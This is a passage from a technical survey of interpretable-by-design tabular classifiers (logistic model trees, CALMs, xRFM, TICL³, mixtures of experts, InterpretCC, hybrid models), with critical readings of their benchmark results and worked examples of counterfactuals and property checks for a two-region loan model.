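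Logistic model trees split the input space with thresholds and put a logistic regression in each leaf. They are usually easier to read than trees of oblique splits. With 20 features, a path of four oblique splits can contain 84 weights and constants, while a path of four thresholds followed by a logistic regression contains four thresholds and 21 numbers. A person can also describe the leaf's region in words, such as "income above 30,000 and age under 40". But the weight on income may be positive in one leaf and negative in another, so the reader has to look at every leaf to learn how income affects predictions in general.

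Local models in the leaves also change which splits are useful. On the exclusive-or square, a greedy algorithm would choose the cut at x₁ = 0 if it fitted a logistic regression on each side of every candidate threshold. With 20 features and 100 thresholds each, it would fit 4,000 regressions to choose a single split.

### The Learning Hyperplane Tree

In *Learning Hyperplane Tree*, Li, Xu and Armstrong (2025) use both oblique splits and linear leaves, and avoid most of the search. They grow one tree per class to separate that class from the rest. At each split, a feature's weight is the difference between its average in the target class and its average in the other classes, divided by the largest such difference. The most distinctive feature has a weight of 1 or −1, and the user can drop features with small weights. The algorithm then sets the threshold to split off the largest possible group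 that contains only target-class examples or only examples from other classes. If that group is too small, it uses a compromise threshold instead.

The weights are easy to compute and explain, but they don't capture interactions between features. On the exclusive-or square, both classes average zero on both features, so the differences between the class averages are all zero and the method has no direction in which to split.

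Each leaf contains a linear function, cut off at 0 and 1, that gives the degree to which an input belongs to the target class. Li and colleagues call this a least-squares fit, but they compute each coefficient from one feature at a time, which gives the least-squares solution only if the features are uncorrelated. If a table contained the same measurement twice, the leaf would count its effect twice.

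The reported accuracy is high. On WDBC, the breast-tumour data used earlier, the method classified all the test cases correctly, compared with 93.9% for CART and 97.4% for the best boosted trees. The test set has 114 tumours, so the lead over boosted trees is three cases on one random split. On Wine, the reported percentages imply a test set of 37 wines for the new method and 36 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost, so the two methods may have been tested on different data. Li and colleagues used forests of several trees on five of their nine datasets, including most of the larger ones, so those five results don't show how accurate a single tree that a person could read would be.

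### Several curves for each feature

A linear leaf gives each feature a constant slope. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each slope with a curve, so the logit is a constant plus the value of each feature's curve. A GAM can represent the diagonal boundary with one rising curve and one falling curve, but it cannot represent exclusive-or, because the effect of each feature depends on the other.

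*Conditionally Additive Local Models*, or CALMs, give a feature several curves and use a small tree to choose among them. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) writes the model as

z(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where the version of each curve fᵢ depends on thresholds on the other features. On the exclusive-or square, a single test of x₁ would choose between a rising and a falling curve for x₂. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, it adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

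Each feature has its own tree, which by default has depth two and therefore at most four curves. A single tree shared by all the features would have to split the effect of humidity by working day just because the effect of the hour differs between working days and other days. With separate trees, ten features with four curves each can form about a million different additive models from only 40 curves, and each curve is still fitted to a reasonable share of the data.

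Fitting a CALM takes several steps:

1. Train an opaque reference model, by default XGBoost.
2. For each feature, measure how much its effect in the reference model differs between examples. If the variation is at or above the median for all features, grow a tree that divides the examples into groups where the effect is more uniform. Each split must reduce the variation by more than 5%.
3. Add trees one at a time, as long as each explains at least one more percentage point of the variation in the reference model's predictions. This removes duplicates, since an interaction between two features usually produces a tree for both.
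4. Discard the reference model and fit the curves to the original data, using only the examples in a curve's region to update it.

A reader can work out a CALM's final prediction from its curves, but the region boundaries come from the reference model, so a CALM cannot capture an interaction that the reference model missed.

A feature's own curves may not show its full effect, because the feature may also have a threshold at which another feature's effect changes. In the rental model, the effect of temperature changes between 6 am and 7 am, so moving the hour across that point changes the prediction by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour's own curve indicates. The plots mark such jumps with a dotted line and an arrow showing their direction, but the exact size depends on the other features.

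The table shows accuracy on the ten classification datasets, averaged over five splits of the data. The pairwise model is a GAM with added surfaces for selected pairs of features.

| Data | GAM | CALM | Pairwise model | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.870 |
| Appendicitis | 0.868 | 0.841 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| Bank (marketing) | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.910 |
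| Churn (lost customers) | 0.887 | 0.958 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.683 | 0.678 | 0.684 | 0.664 |
| HELOC (credit) | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.717 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.858 | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.885 |
| MIMIC2 (intensive care) | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0.887 | 0.890 |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | 0.827 | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.900 |
| SPECTF (heart scans) | 0.894 | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.857 |

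Most of the benefit comes from Churn, where the extra curves close almost the whole gap between the GAM and XGBoost. On half of the datasets, the GAM was already about as good as XGBoost, so there was little to gain. The paper states that CALMs never underperform GAMs, but it counts a difference as a loss only if it exceeds the standard deviation across the five tests. The drops of nearly three points on Appendicitis (106 examples) and SPECTF (349 examples) therefore count as draws. These datasets are too small to show whether the losses are real.

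On 14 further datasets, where the task was to predict a number, CALMs beat the GAM on eight and tied on six. They lost to the pairwise model on eight and to XGBoost on 11. On the rental data, deeper trees reduce the typical error from 100 for the GAM to 74 at depth one, 62 at depth two and 57 at depth three, compared with 39 for XGBoost. The number of curves for the hour also rises with depth, from one for the GAM to two, four and eight. In the classification tests, a CALM had on average about eight more curves than a GAM, while the pairwise model had about 15 surfaces.

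### Kernel machines in the leaves

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, put a much more flexible local model in each leaf. It is a kernel machine, which computes

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a stored example, K is a similarity that falls with distance, and αᵢ is a fitted coefficient. An ordinary kernel machine fixes its measure of distance in advance, so irrelevant features can make similar cases look different. xRFM learns the measure from the matrix

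M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) gives how fast the prediction changes with each feature at example i. The diagonal of M therefore holds the average squared slope for each feature. xRFM alternates between fitting the kernel machine and using M to give influential features more weight in the distance, usually for at most ten rounds.

At each split, xRFM fits a kernel machine to a sample of the data. It uses the same matrix to find the direction along which the machine's predictions change most, then splits the examples in half at their median along that direction. It stops splitting when a leaf has at most 60,000 examples, so a training set of 500,000 needs four levels of splits and 16 leaves.

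In a test on synthetic data, the target depended on one set of three features when x₀ was positive and on a different set otherwise. xRFM split on x₀ and identified the right features on each side. A single kernel machine would have identified all seven features as relevant without showing which ones mattered on each side.

Beaglehole and colleagues tested xRFM on TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets. xRFM had the best results on the 100 regression datasets. The table shows average accuracy on the 200 classification datasets. TabPFN-v2 is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables that takes a new table's labelled rows as input and makes predictions without further training. CatBoost is a boosted-tree program.

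| Classification task | xRFM | TabPFN-v2 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, up to 10,000 examples | 0.856 | 0.864 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| Two classes, more examples | 0.845 | 0.834 | 0.827 | 0.807 |
| Three to ten classes | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.819 | 0.767 |
| More than ten classes | 0.718 | – | 0.679 | 0.538 |

TabPFN-v2 used at most 10,000 examples per dataset, which may explain its lower accuracy on the larger ones. Only seven of the 300 datasets were large enough for xRFM to split at all. On the rest, xRFM was a single kernel machine, so these results provide almost no evidence about the effect of dividing the input space. On five of the seven datasets that were split, xRFM had a lower error than an earlier single kernel machine, though part of that gain may come from other improvements to the kernel machine.

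A test on 12 large classification datasets gives better evidence about the splits. With a hard gate and oblique splits along learned directions, the average error was 17.64%. Making the gate soft after training reduced the error to 17.58%, so the hard gate lowered accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. Splitting on the most informative single feature instead, also with a soft gate, gave 17.57%. The oblique splits were therefore no more accurate on average than axis-aligned ones, which are much easier to read.

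Most of xRFM remains opaque whichever splits it uses. A reader can follow the path to a leaf, but the prediction there is a sum of up to 60,000 similarities. The matrix M summarizes which features matter in a region. In data about taxi tips, for instance, the pickup location was important in one leaf and less so in another. But the diagonal of M contains squared slopes, so it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. If income raised the predicted risk for half the applicants in a leaf and lowered it for the other half, the entry for income could be as large as if it raised the risk for everyone.

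Different ways of reading M can also identify different features as most important. For breast tumours, the largest diagonal entry was for the average number of concave points, while the main direction gave most weight to the variability of compactness. Beaglehole and colleagues leave it to future work to test how well M explains predictions compared with other methods.

### Path, leaf and accuracy

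The designs put their complexity in different places. The table gives typical sizes.

| Design | Path to a leaf | Terms in the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal tree | Up to four or five thresholds | One class |
| Logistic model tree | One threshold per split | One weight per feature and a constant |
| Learning Hyperplane Tree | One weighted sum per split, in a separate tree for each class | One weight per feature and a constant |
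| CALM | Up to two thresholds for each feature | One curve value per feature and a constant |
| xRFM | Up to four weighted sums for 500,000 examples | Up to 60,000 similarities |

No single test compares the accuracy of all these designs, but two papers report results on the Magic telescope data. A CART tree reached 83.9%, a GAM 85.8%, a CALM 86.5% and a forest of Learning Hyperplane Trees 86.7%. XGBoost reached 88.1% in one paper and 88.5% in the other. The difference between the CALM and the forest is too small to matter, because the two papers split the data differently. The CALM is a single model with about ten extra curves, and it beat the GAM by only 0.7 points.

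xRFM has the strongest results across many datasets, but a short path is of little use to a reader when nearly all the computation happens in the leaf. Its advantage over readable models also varies. On the two-class tasks of TabArena-Lite, another benchmark in the xRFM paper, xRFM had a rating of 1310 and a boosted additive model 1296. That gap corresponds to winning about 52% of head-to-head comparisons. On tasks with more classes, the ratings were 1357 and 1168, or about 75%.

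## Opaque gates with simple local models

xRFM combines a readable path with an opaque leaf. Other designs do the reverse. An opaque network looks at the input and picks a region, a set of similar training examples or a set of features, and a simple rule then makes the prediction. The aim is to keep most of a network's accuracy while showing the user a short formula.

### What the formula explains

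In many of these designs, the score for a class has the form

s(x) = w(x)·x + b(x)

The weights w(x) and the constant b(x) depend on what the network selects for the input x. Given that selection, the score is easy to explain, since feature i adds wᵢ(x)xᵢ to it. The formula doesn't explain the selection.

Suppose an opaque network splits the exclusive-or square at x₁ = 0, and the local models have logits of 3x₂ on the right and −3x₂ on the left. At (1, 1), x₂ contributes 3 to the logit and x₁ contributes nothing. Yet changing only x₁, by moving to (−1, 1), lowers the probability of "same" from 0.95 to 0.05, because the network switches to the other local model.

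For this reason, Seo, Lin and Li (2021) say in *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks* that an explanation must cover both how the model divides the input space and the prediction in each region. They use a neural network to find the regions, then fit decision trees to describe them as a post-hoc explanation of the gate.

At the extreme, a network generates a new linear classifier for every input. A rejected applicant then can't use the weights to work out which change would reverse the decision, because the network will generate different weights for the changed application. *HyConEx* (Marszalek, Movsum-zada et al., 2025) trains such a network to also propose a counterfactual for each alternative class. Training penalises a proposal if the classifier generated for it doesn't give the intended class. This makes valid proposals more likely but doesn't guarantee them,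 so a user still has to run the model on the changed input to check.

### TICL³ step by step

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use the tabular foundation model TabICLv2 to find the neighbourhood for each prediction. Their method, TICL³, works as follows:

1. Split the training rows into five parts. For each part, TabICLv2 reads the labelled rows of the other four and produces class probabilities and a representation for every row. A representation is a list of numbers taken from inside the network.
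2. Fit one shared linear model to these probabilities, using all the rows. A penalty pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero.
3. For a new input, compute its representation and retrieve the 400 training rows with the most similar ones. More similar rows get more weight. A row whose similarity is 0.1 lower than another's counts 37% as much.
4. On those rows, fit a second linear model to the errors of the shared one.
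5. Add the coefficients and constants of the two models. The sum is the rule that scores each class.

Suppose the shared model gives income a coefficient of 0.10 in the score for "will repay" and the local correction is −0.04, so the combined coefficient is 0.06. If an applicant's income is two units above the average on the model's scale, income contributes 2 × 0.06 = 0.12 to the score. The contributions and a baseline add up exactly to the score. TICL³ then raises scores below 0 to 0, lowers scores above 1 to 1, and rescales them all to sum to one, so the contributions may not add up to the final probability. The contributions also leave out any effect that income had on which 400 rows the method retrieved.

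Eisenberg and colleagues ran 386 evaluations on datasets from four benchmark collections. The table shows average accuracy.

| Collection | Datasets | TabICLv2 | TICL³ | Best tree ensemble | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 0.872 | 0.856 | 0.849 | 0.764 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.867 | 0.806 |
| TALENT | 181 | 0.830 | 0.817 | 0.799 | 0.738 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 0.839 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.780 |

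TICL³ is 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points below TabICLv2 and 0.7 to 1.8 above the best tree ensemble. It beat CatBoost in 266 of the 386 evaluations. However, the training sets had at most 1,600 rows, and the tree ensembles ran with fixed, untuned settings. Both choices probably favour TICL³, and the results provide little evidence about larger tables.

Much of the accuracy depends on the opaque retrieval step. On ten datasets, the shared linear model alone was right 76.1% of the time, and adding the local correction raised this to 89.9%. The local model alone did slightly better, at 90.2%, but all its contributions were zero for 32% of inputs. In this test, the shared model's main benefit was to give every input some explanation.

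A faster variant fits up to 64 regional linear models in advance and blends the eight whose central examples are most similar to the input. Its accuracy is within 0.3 points of the main version's on each of the four collections. But for 43.8% of the queries on real data, every coefficient for the predicted class was zero, so the coefficients couldn't explain the prediction. It depended entirely on which models the gate blended and on their constants. The zeros are partly due to the variant's settings, since it has no shared model and uses a penalty ten times as strong. Eisenberg and colleagues don't recommend the variant as a method of explanation.

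They also warn that, even in the main version, a feature with a zero coefficient may still have had an influence by affecting the retrieval or the fitted coefficients. Three of their artificial tasks contain such a feature, whose sign decides which of two formulas generates the label. If the feature has the same sign in all the retrieved rows, its coefficient may be close to zero even though it determined which formula applied.

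These three tasks and a fourth also measured how well explanations identify the features that generated each label, on a scale where 1 means exactly the right ones. TICL³ scored between 0.51 and 0.55, and averaged higher than the three other readable models in the test. LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a linear model around one input, scored between 0.52 and 0.96 when applied to TabICLv2, and beat TICL³ on every task. The two explain different predictors, so the comparison is not direct, but it does show that a formula can give a predictor's score exactly and still miss features that matter.

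### A fixed list of local models

TICL³ fits a new rule for every input, so nobody can inspect all its rules in advance. *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a fixed list of local models. The method first trains the gate and the local models together, with a penalty for leaving local models idle, then freezes the local models and trains the gate further. For each prediction, it uses only the local model with the highest gate weight.

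The gate can be linear or a neural network, and comparing the two shows how much accuracy is lost with a transparent gate. The table shows typical errors in predicting sales at the Rossmann chain of shops. All the mixtures have 20 local models. Soft trees are decision trees whose splits give some weight to both branches.

| Design | Error |
|---|---|
| One linear model | 1,499 |
| Linear gate, linear local models | 1,299 |
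| Network gate, linear local models | 671 |
| One soft tree | 1,181 |
| Linear gate, soft trees | 821 |
| Network gate, soft trees | 548 |
| Neural network alone | 458 |

Replacing the linear gate with a network cut the error by about half for linear local models and by a third for soft trees. Here the hard part of the problem was choosing the region, which the opaque gate did. An opaque gate gave no advantage in 27 forecasting tests on electricity, climate and similar data, where mixtures with a linear gate had the lowest error in 16 cases and those with a network gate in 14, counting ties.

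An opaque gate can also distort the local models. In an artificial dataset with three groups, the target equalled a different feature in each group. Each local model gave most weight to the right feature when the gate was linear, but one gave most weight to a wrong feature when the gate was a network. A person could see this mistake by reading the local model's weights. Ismail and colleagues suggest using post-hoc methods to find out why a network gate assigns an input to a particular local model, which brings back the problem the design was meant to avoid.

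Their user study involved 15 people and 77 sales predictions. Participants saw an explanation and judged whether a change to the input would raise the prediction, lower it or leave it the same. They were right 69% of the time with the mixture's explanations and 42% of the time with explanations of a neural network produced by SHAP, a post-hoc method. They trusted the mixture's explanation more in 87% of cases. But the mixture had a linear gate and linear local models, so the results provide no evidence about opaque gates. The two explanations also described different models, and a linear model's response to a change is easier to predict regardless of the explanation.

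### Groups of features that people specify

In InterpretCC, the explanation is a list of inputs instead of a formula. *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In feature gating, one network selects a few features and a second network predicts from those alone. In group routing, people first sort the features into meaningful groups, each with its own network, and the gate then selects some groups and weights their predictions. The local models are also opaque, so the user learns which groups counted and how much, but not how the values within a group led to the prediction.

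In one application, Swamy and colleagues predicted early in an online course whether a student would pass, using 45 measures of activity such as video clicks. They grouped the measures in three ways: by the research paper that had proposed them, by dimensions of learning such as effort and regularity, and by asking GPT-4. Across four courses, the three groupings had average accuracies of 75.6%, 77.6% and 78.1%, with passing and failing students counted equally, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary network. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so grouping did not clearly help or hurt.

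On the breast-tumour data used earlier, group routing reached 94.9% accuracy, the ordinary network 89.7%, and feature gating only 78.2%. The ordinary network was a weak baseline, since logistic regression reached 94.7% in Prasanth and Sharma's tests, though on different splits.

In the user study, 56 teachers saw predictions for four students and rated four kinds of explanation from 1 to 5 on usefulness, trustworthiness, actionability, completeness and conciseness. The overall scores were 3.78 for feature gating, 3.41 for group routing, 3.38 for a network whose predictions are explained by similar examples, and 3.20 for a network that adds up one curve per feature. Feature gating clearly outscored the last two on every criterion except completeness. Group routing, which depends on groups specified by people, scored barely higher than the example-based network overall, but about as high as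 feature gating on conciseness. The study measured teachers' preferences and did not test whether they understood the model or could predict its behaviour. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the way they presented the explanations may have influenced the ratings.

### What a selector can hide

Swamy and colleagues want their models to support statements such as "the student's regularity and video watching were the only aspects used for this prediction". But the gate takes all 45 features as input before discarding most of them, so the statement is true only of the networks that make the prediction, not of the whole model.

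The features a selector discards can still strongly affect the prediction. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined a model in which a selector picks a single pixel from an image of a handwritten digit and a second network predicts the digit from that pixel. The model was right 96% of the time. One pixel's value can't contain that much information about a digit, so the selector must have classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it picked. They prove that if the input fully determines the class and there are no more classes than features, one selected feature is always enough to encode the class this way.

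They also prove that such selectors tend to omit features that only determine which branch applies. In their medical example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, determines whether heart imaging or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's risk of death. The selector can use the troponin level to choose the right scan without including troponin among the selected features. The second network infers the branch from which scan it receives, so the explanation omits a test that mattered for every patient.

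*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extends this result to cases where the same feature is sometimes selected and sometimes not. Suppose a café's profit depends on hot chocolate sales below 20°C and on iced drinks above it. If the model replaces unselected features with zero, the selector can zero out the temperature on every warm day, and the zero then means "warm". *Hide&Seek* derives a minimum rate of such errors and finds that trained models often come close to it. InterpretCC also trains its selector and predictor together, so it may have the same problem.

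One way to prevent the signalling, used by Ellinson and colleagues, is to replace part of each unselected feature with a value drawn at random from the data, which makes a blanked-out feature hard to recognise. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) describes a stricter method, which reveals features one round at a time. The selector bases each decision only on features it has already revealed and can't take any of them back, so it cannot pass on information about a feature that is missing from the explanation. A person may still not understand why it chose each feature, but the list of features that influenced the prediction is complete.

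### Covering only part of the input space

Another compromise is to give some inputs a fully transparent decision and leave the rest to an opaque model. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) defines the transparency of such a hybrid as the share of the data that the interpretable model handles, which ranges from zero for an opaque model used alone to one for an interpretable model used alone.

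Rafique, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency Promotion with Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, give each class k a linear score wₖ·x and a threshold θₖ. The linear models claim an input for class k if

wₖ·x − wⱼ·x ≥ θₖ for every other class j

If no class's score leads the others by enough to meet its threshold, an opaque model classifies the input. With scores of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5, the first class leads by 0.8, which is enough if its threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 1. Training minimises a measure of error plus a multiple of the sum of the thresholds, so increasing the multiplier lowers the thresholds and lets the linear models classify more inputs.

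The gate here is transparent, unlike those above. Each claimed region is a convex polyhedron, as with a linear gate, and the same few weights determine both whether an input is claimed and which class it gets. A reader can therefore check the whole decision for any input in these regions. The drawback is that the unclaimed inputs are the ones near the boundaries between classes, so borderline applicants get no explanation, though they may have more reason to ask for one than clear-cut applicants do.

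The share of inputs that the linear models can handle without losing accuracy depends on the data. On a five-class dataset from a survey of children's illnesses in India, a random forest had an accuracy of 66.0%, and the hybrid reached 66.4% with the linear models handling 77.7% of cases. On two other datasets, about coupons and forest cover, accuracy fell steadily as the linear models handled more inputs. The hybrid of Ismail and colleagues uses an extra gate, placed before the mixture, to send some inputs to a pretrained network. On the Rossmann data, it assigned 43% of cases to soft trees with an error of 452, about the same as the network's 458. Ferry and Laberge (2023) report in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* that hybrids can outperform the opaque model alone, and suggest that sending some inputs to a simpler model reduces overfitting.

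Rafique and colleagues also surveyed 71 people about predicting which customers would stay with a company, and kept the 61 who passed a test question. The largest group said they would give up at most 5% accuracy for an interpretable model. The participants then chose between an opaque model, a linear model and a hybrid that covered half the cases. When the hybrid's loss of accuracy was halved, more people chose it, mostly those with technical backgrounds. But the linear model always lost the most accuracy that the participant had said they would tolerate, which made it unattractive. The survey shows that people's preferences differ, but it provides little evidence of how many would choose a hybrid in practice.

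### Whether this counts as interpretable by design

Eisenberg and colleagues call TICL³ interpretable by design because the coefficients it reports are the ones that compute the score. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, these coefficients cannot be wrong about the rule behind a prediction. A defender can add that every fitted model has an unexplained step behind it. Few people who use logistic regression follow the numerical procedure that produced its coefficients, and TICL³ can be seen as repeating that procedure for each input. Swamy and colleagues argue that an opaque gate also keeps explanations short. In their view, users want to know which features counted and how much because they can act on that, but they cannot act on the reason those features were selected.

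The comparison with ordinary training is weaker than it looks, because a logistic regression is trained before any applicant arrives and then applies the same coefficients to everyone. With an opaque gate, two applicants can face different rules, and neither can find out why. The argument about action is also weakened, because changing a feature may lead the gate to choose a different rule, as on the exclusive-or square.

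A local model's linear form doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. Any classifier can be written as a "local linear model" by setting every weight to zero and letting the constant equal the classifier's own score. Each prediction would then come with an exact but useless formula. The all-zero explanations from the regional variant of TICL³ come close to this in practice.

The label "interpretable by design" therefore fits the local rule but not the whole classifier. How much that matters depends on how far the gate can move the prediction, which a reader can check in some designs. If the gate chooses from a fixed list of 20 local models, a reader can run all 20 on the same input. If they agree on the class, the gate's choice made no difference to the decision. *Neural Additive Experts*, by Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, describes a model that limits the gate's influence. The model has several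 curves for each feature and an opaque gate that weights them according to the other features. A penalty pulls each feature's curves together, and the model approaches an ordinary GAM as the penalty grows. A reader can see the highest and lowest contribution that each feature could have made at its current value, whatever the gate did. On the paper's housing data, a stronger penalty narrowed these ranges but could also make the predictions less accurate.

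## Tracing and checking a decision, compared with a neural network

If the gate and the local models are both simple, a person can follow a decision from the input to the answer. A computer can also check whether a statement holds for every possible input. Much of the same mathematics applies to neural networks with ReLU units, because they are also linear within regions and differ mainly in how many regions they have.

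### A loan decision with two regions

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two features. The first, r, is debt in tenths of yearly income, so r = 3 means debts worth 30% of income. The second, h, is years of credit history. The gate splits at h = 3, and each region has its own logit:

z = 0.5 − r + 0.5h in the short-history region (h below 3)

z = 2 − 0.8r + 0.1h in the long-history region (h of 3 or more)

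The lender approves the loan if the logit is at least 0, which corresponds to a probability of repayment of at least 0.5.

An applicant with r = 3 and h = 2 falls in the short-history region. The full computation of the logit is 0.5 (constant) − 3 (debt) + 1 (credit history) = −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.18, so the lender refuses. A reader can also apply the other rule to the same applicant. It gives 2 − 2.4 + 0.2 = −0.2, which is also a refusal, so the gate affected the probability but not the decision.

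The weights in one region don't describe the effect of a change that moves the applicant into the other. In the short-history region, each additional year of history adds 0.5 to the logit. But if this applicant's history grows from two years to three, the logit rises by 1.4, from −1.5 to −0.1, and 0.9 of that rise comes from the change of rule. At r = 3, the probability climbs gradually to 0.27 as h approaches 3, then jumps to 0.48 at h = 3.

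### The nearest approval

The refused applicant may want a counterfactual, the nearest application that the lender would have approved. Within the short-history region, it is r = 1.8 and h = 2.6, at a distance of √(1.2² + 0.6²) = 1.34. A nearer one lies across the boundary, at r = 2.875 and h = 3, at a distance of √(0.125² + 1²) = 1.01. A search limited to the applicant's own region would return the first, which requires waiting seven months and paying off 40% of the debt. The second requires waiting a full year but paying off only about 4%.

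The search therefore has to cover every region. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, solve the problem separately in each leaf with the desired class and keep the best answer. This gives the exact optimum for any tree with hard splits, and they note that this holds even when the leaves contain something more complex than a single class. With flat boundaries and linear local models, each region's problem is a linear program if it minimizes a weighted sum of the changes, and a quadratic program if it minimizes the squared distance. Standard solvers handle both quickly, even with thousands of features.

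Finding the nearest point in each leaf of an ordinary tree with axis-aligned splits doesn't require a solver. Any feature already within the leaf's limits stays as it is, and any other feature moves to the nearest limit. If a leaf requires r to be at most 2 and h to be at least 4, the nearest point to the applicant above is r = 2, h = 4.

The answer depends on how the lender measures distance. The figures above treat a year of history as equal to a tenth of income. If a year counted twice as much, the change within the short-history region would have length 1.46 and the one across the boundary 2.00, so the recommendation would switch. The applicant may also be unable to change some features. If the applicant can't wait, h stays at 2 and the debt has to fall to r = 1.5. The same programs can easily include constraints like this one.

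A nearest counterfactual also tends to lie right at the edge of approval. If the lender later recorded the debt as 2.9 instead of 2.875, the logit would be −0.02 and the lender would refuse again. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) presents a method for finding counterfactuals that remain valid under small changes. With errors of up to 0.1 allowed in each feature, the answer becomes r = 2.775 and h = 3.1, at a distance of 1.12. A fast version of the method requires all the variations to stay in one leaf, so it can return a more distant answer than necessary, because a point near the border of two approved leaves would also be safe.

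The same search also guarantees that no approved application lies within a distance of 1 of the applicant's, so no combination of smaller changes can reverse the refusal. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada point out that finding a counterfactual is formally the same problem as finding an adversarial example, a small change that an attacker makes to trick a classifier.

### The same loan with a soft gate

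Suppose instead that a soft gate gives the long-history rule a weight of σ(4(h − 3)) and the short-history rule the rest. At h = 2, the weights are 0.018 and 0.982, and the two rules give probabilities of 0.45 and 0.18. The applicant's probability is

0.982 × 0.1824 + 0.018 × 0.4502 = 0.187

This blend of the two rules is close to the hard gate's answer.

Near the boundary, the two gates can lead to different decisions. At r = 2.875 and h = 3, the soft gate gives each rule a weight of one half and the probability is 0.40, so the lender would refuse an application that the hard gate only just approves. Finding the nearest approval is also harder with a soft gate, because the blended probability is not a linear function of the features in any region. A numerical search may find a good counterfactual, but a linear or quadratic program can no longer prove that there isn't a nearer one.

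### Checking a property of every decision

A regulator might want to know whether more debt can ever help an applicant. Testing the model on past applicants can find such cases but can't rule them out. In the loan example, inspecting the weights and the gate is enough to prove that more debt never helps any possible applicant. Debt has a negative weight in both regions, so more debt lowers the logit as long as the applicant stays in the same region. The gate uses only credit history, so changing the debt never moves an applicant to the other region.

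The second step is essential because debt can have a negative weight in every region and still raise the logit at a boundary. Suppose the gate instead split on debt at r = 4, with the short-history rule below that point and a logit of 1 − 0.2r at or above it. Both regions would still give debt a negative weight, but an applicant with two years of history would have a logit of −2.4 at r = 3.9 and 0.2 at r = 4, so borrowing more could turn a refusal into an approval.

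For a hard gate with flat boundaries and linear local models, linear programming can check both steps at once. Let e be the change that raises debt by one unit and leaves every other feature alone, and let fᵢ be the logit in region i. For each pair of regions i and j, the program finds the largest value of

fⱼ(x + te) − fᵢ(x)

where x lies in region i, x + te lies in region j and t is at least zero. This is the most that an applicant could gain by taking on more debt while moving from region i to region j. Both the expression and the constraints are linear in x and t, so a solver can find the true maximum. If no pair gives a positive value, the property holds everywhere. A model with five regions needs 25 such programs, including the five in which the applicant stays in the same region. If some pair does give a positive value, the solver also returns a specific applicant who would gain.

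Checking other properties takes only one program per region. Suppose credit histories run from 0 to 40 years, and the lender wants to check whether everyone with debts of at least half their income is rejected. In the short-history region, the highest logit for such an applicant is 0.5 − 5 + 1.5 = −3. In the long-history region, it is 2 − 4 + 4 = 2, at r = 5 and h = 40. The property therefore doesn't hold, because anyone with r = 5 and at least 20 years of history gets a loan. The lender may or may not have intended this, but can discover it before such an applicant applies.

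Curved gates make such proofs harder. The inside of a ball is convex but the outside is not, so a solver that searches only nearby points can miss a better one on the far side of the ball.

### The exact rule inside a ReLU network

It is possible to compute the exact linear formula that a ReLU network applies to a given input. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) present a method called OpenBox that does so. It runs the input through the network and records which hidden units are active, meaning that their output is above zero. With the pattern of active units fixed, a network with two hidden layers computes

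z = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

The W's and b's are the network's weights and constants. D₁ and D₂ are matrices with a 1 on the diagonal for each active unit and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying everything out gives each class one weight per feature and one constant.

The two-unit network for the exclusive-or pattern is small enough to work through by hand. At the corner (1, 1), the first unit is active and the second is not, so the score for "same" minus the score for "different" is x₁ + x₂ − 1. The difference is 1 at that corner, which gives the probability of 0.73 found earlier. The formula applies wherever x₁ + x₂ is positive.

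In general, each hidden unit contributes an inequality that specifies which side of zero its weighted sum lies on. Together these inequalities define the region, which is a convex polyhedron, as with a linear gate. OpenBox removes the many redundant inequalities before showing the boundaries to the user.

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on small networks that classify images of clothing. On 600 test images, OpenBox's formulas reproduced the network's predictions exactly. LIME's approximations were far off when the task was to tell coats from pullovers, and some of its predicted probabilities fell outside the range from 0 to 1. OpenBox also gave about half of the images exactly the same explanation as their most similar neighbour, because the two images were in the same region.

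OpenBox therefore avoids the errors Rudin expects of post-hoc explanations. But Rudin also points out that a perfect explanation would be the original model, and this applies to OpenBox because its complete list of formulas is the network written in another form. A formula is useful to a reader if its region is large and its features are meaningful. In the clothing test, each formula had 784 weights, one for each pixel.

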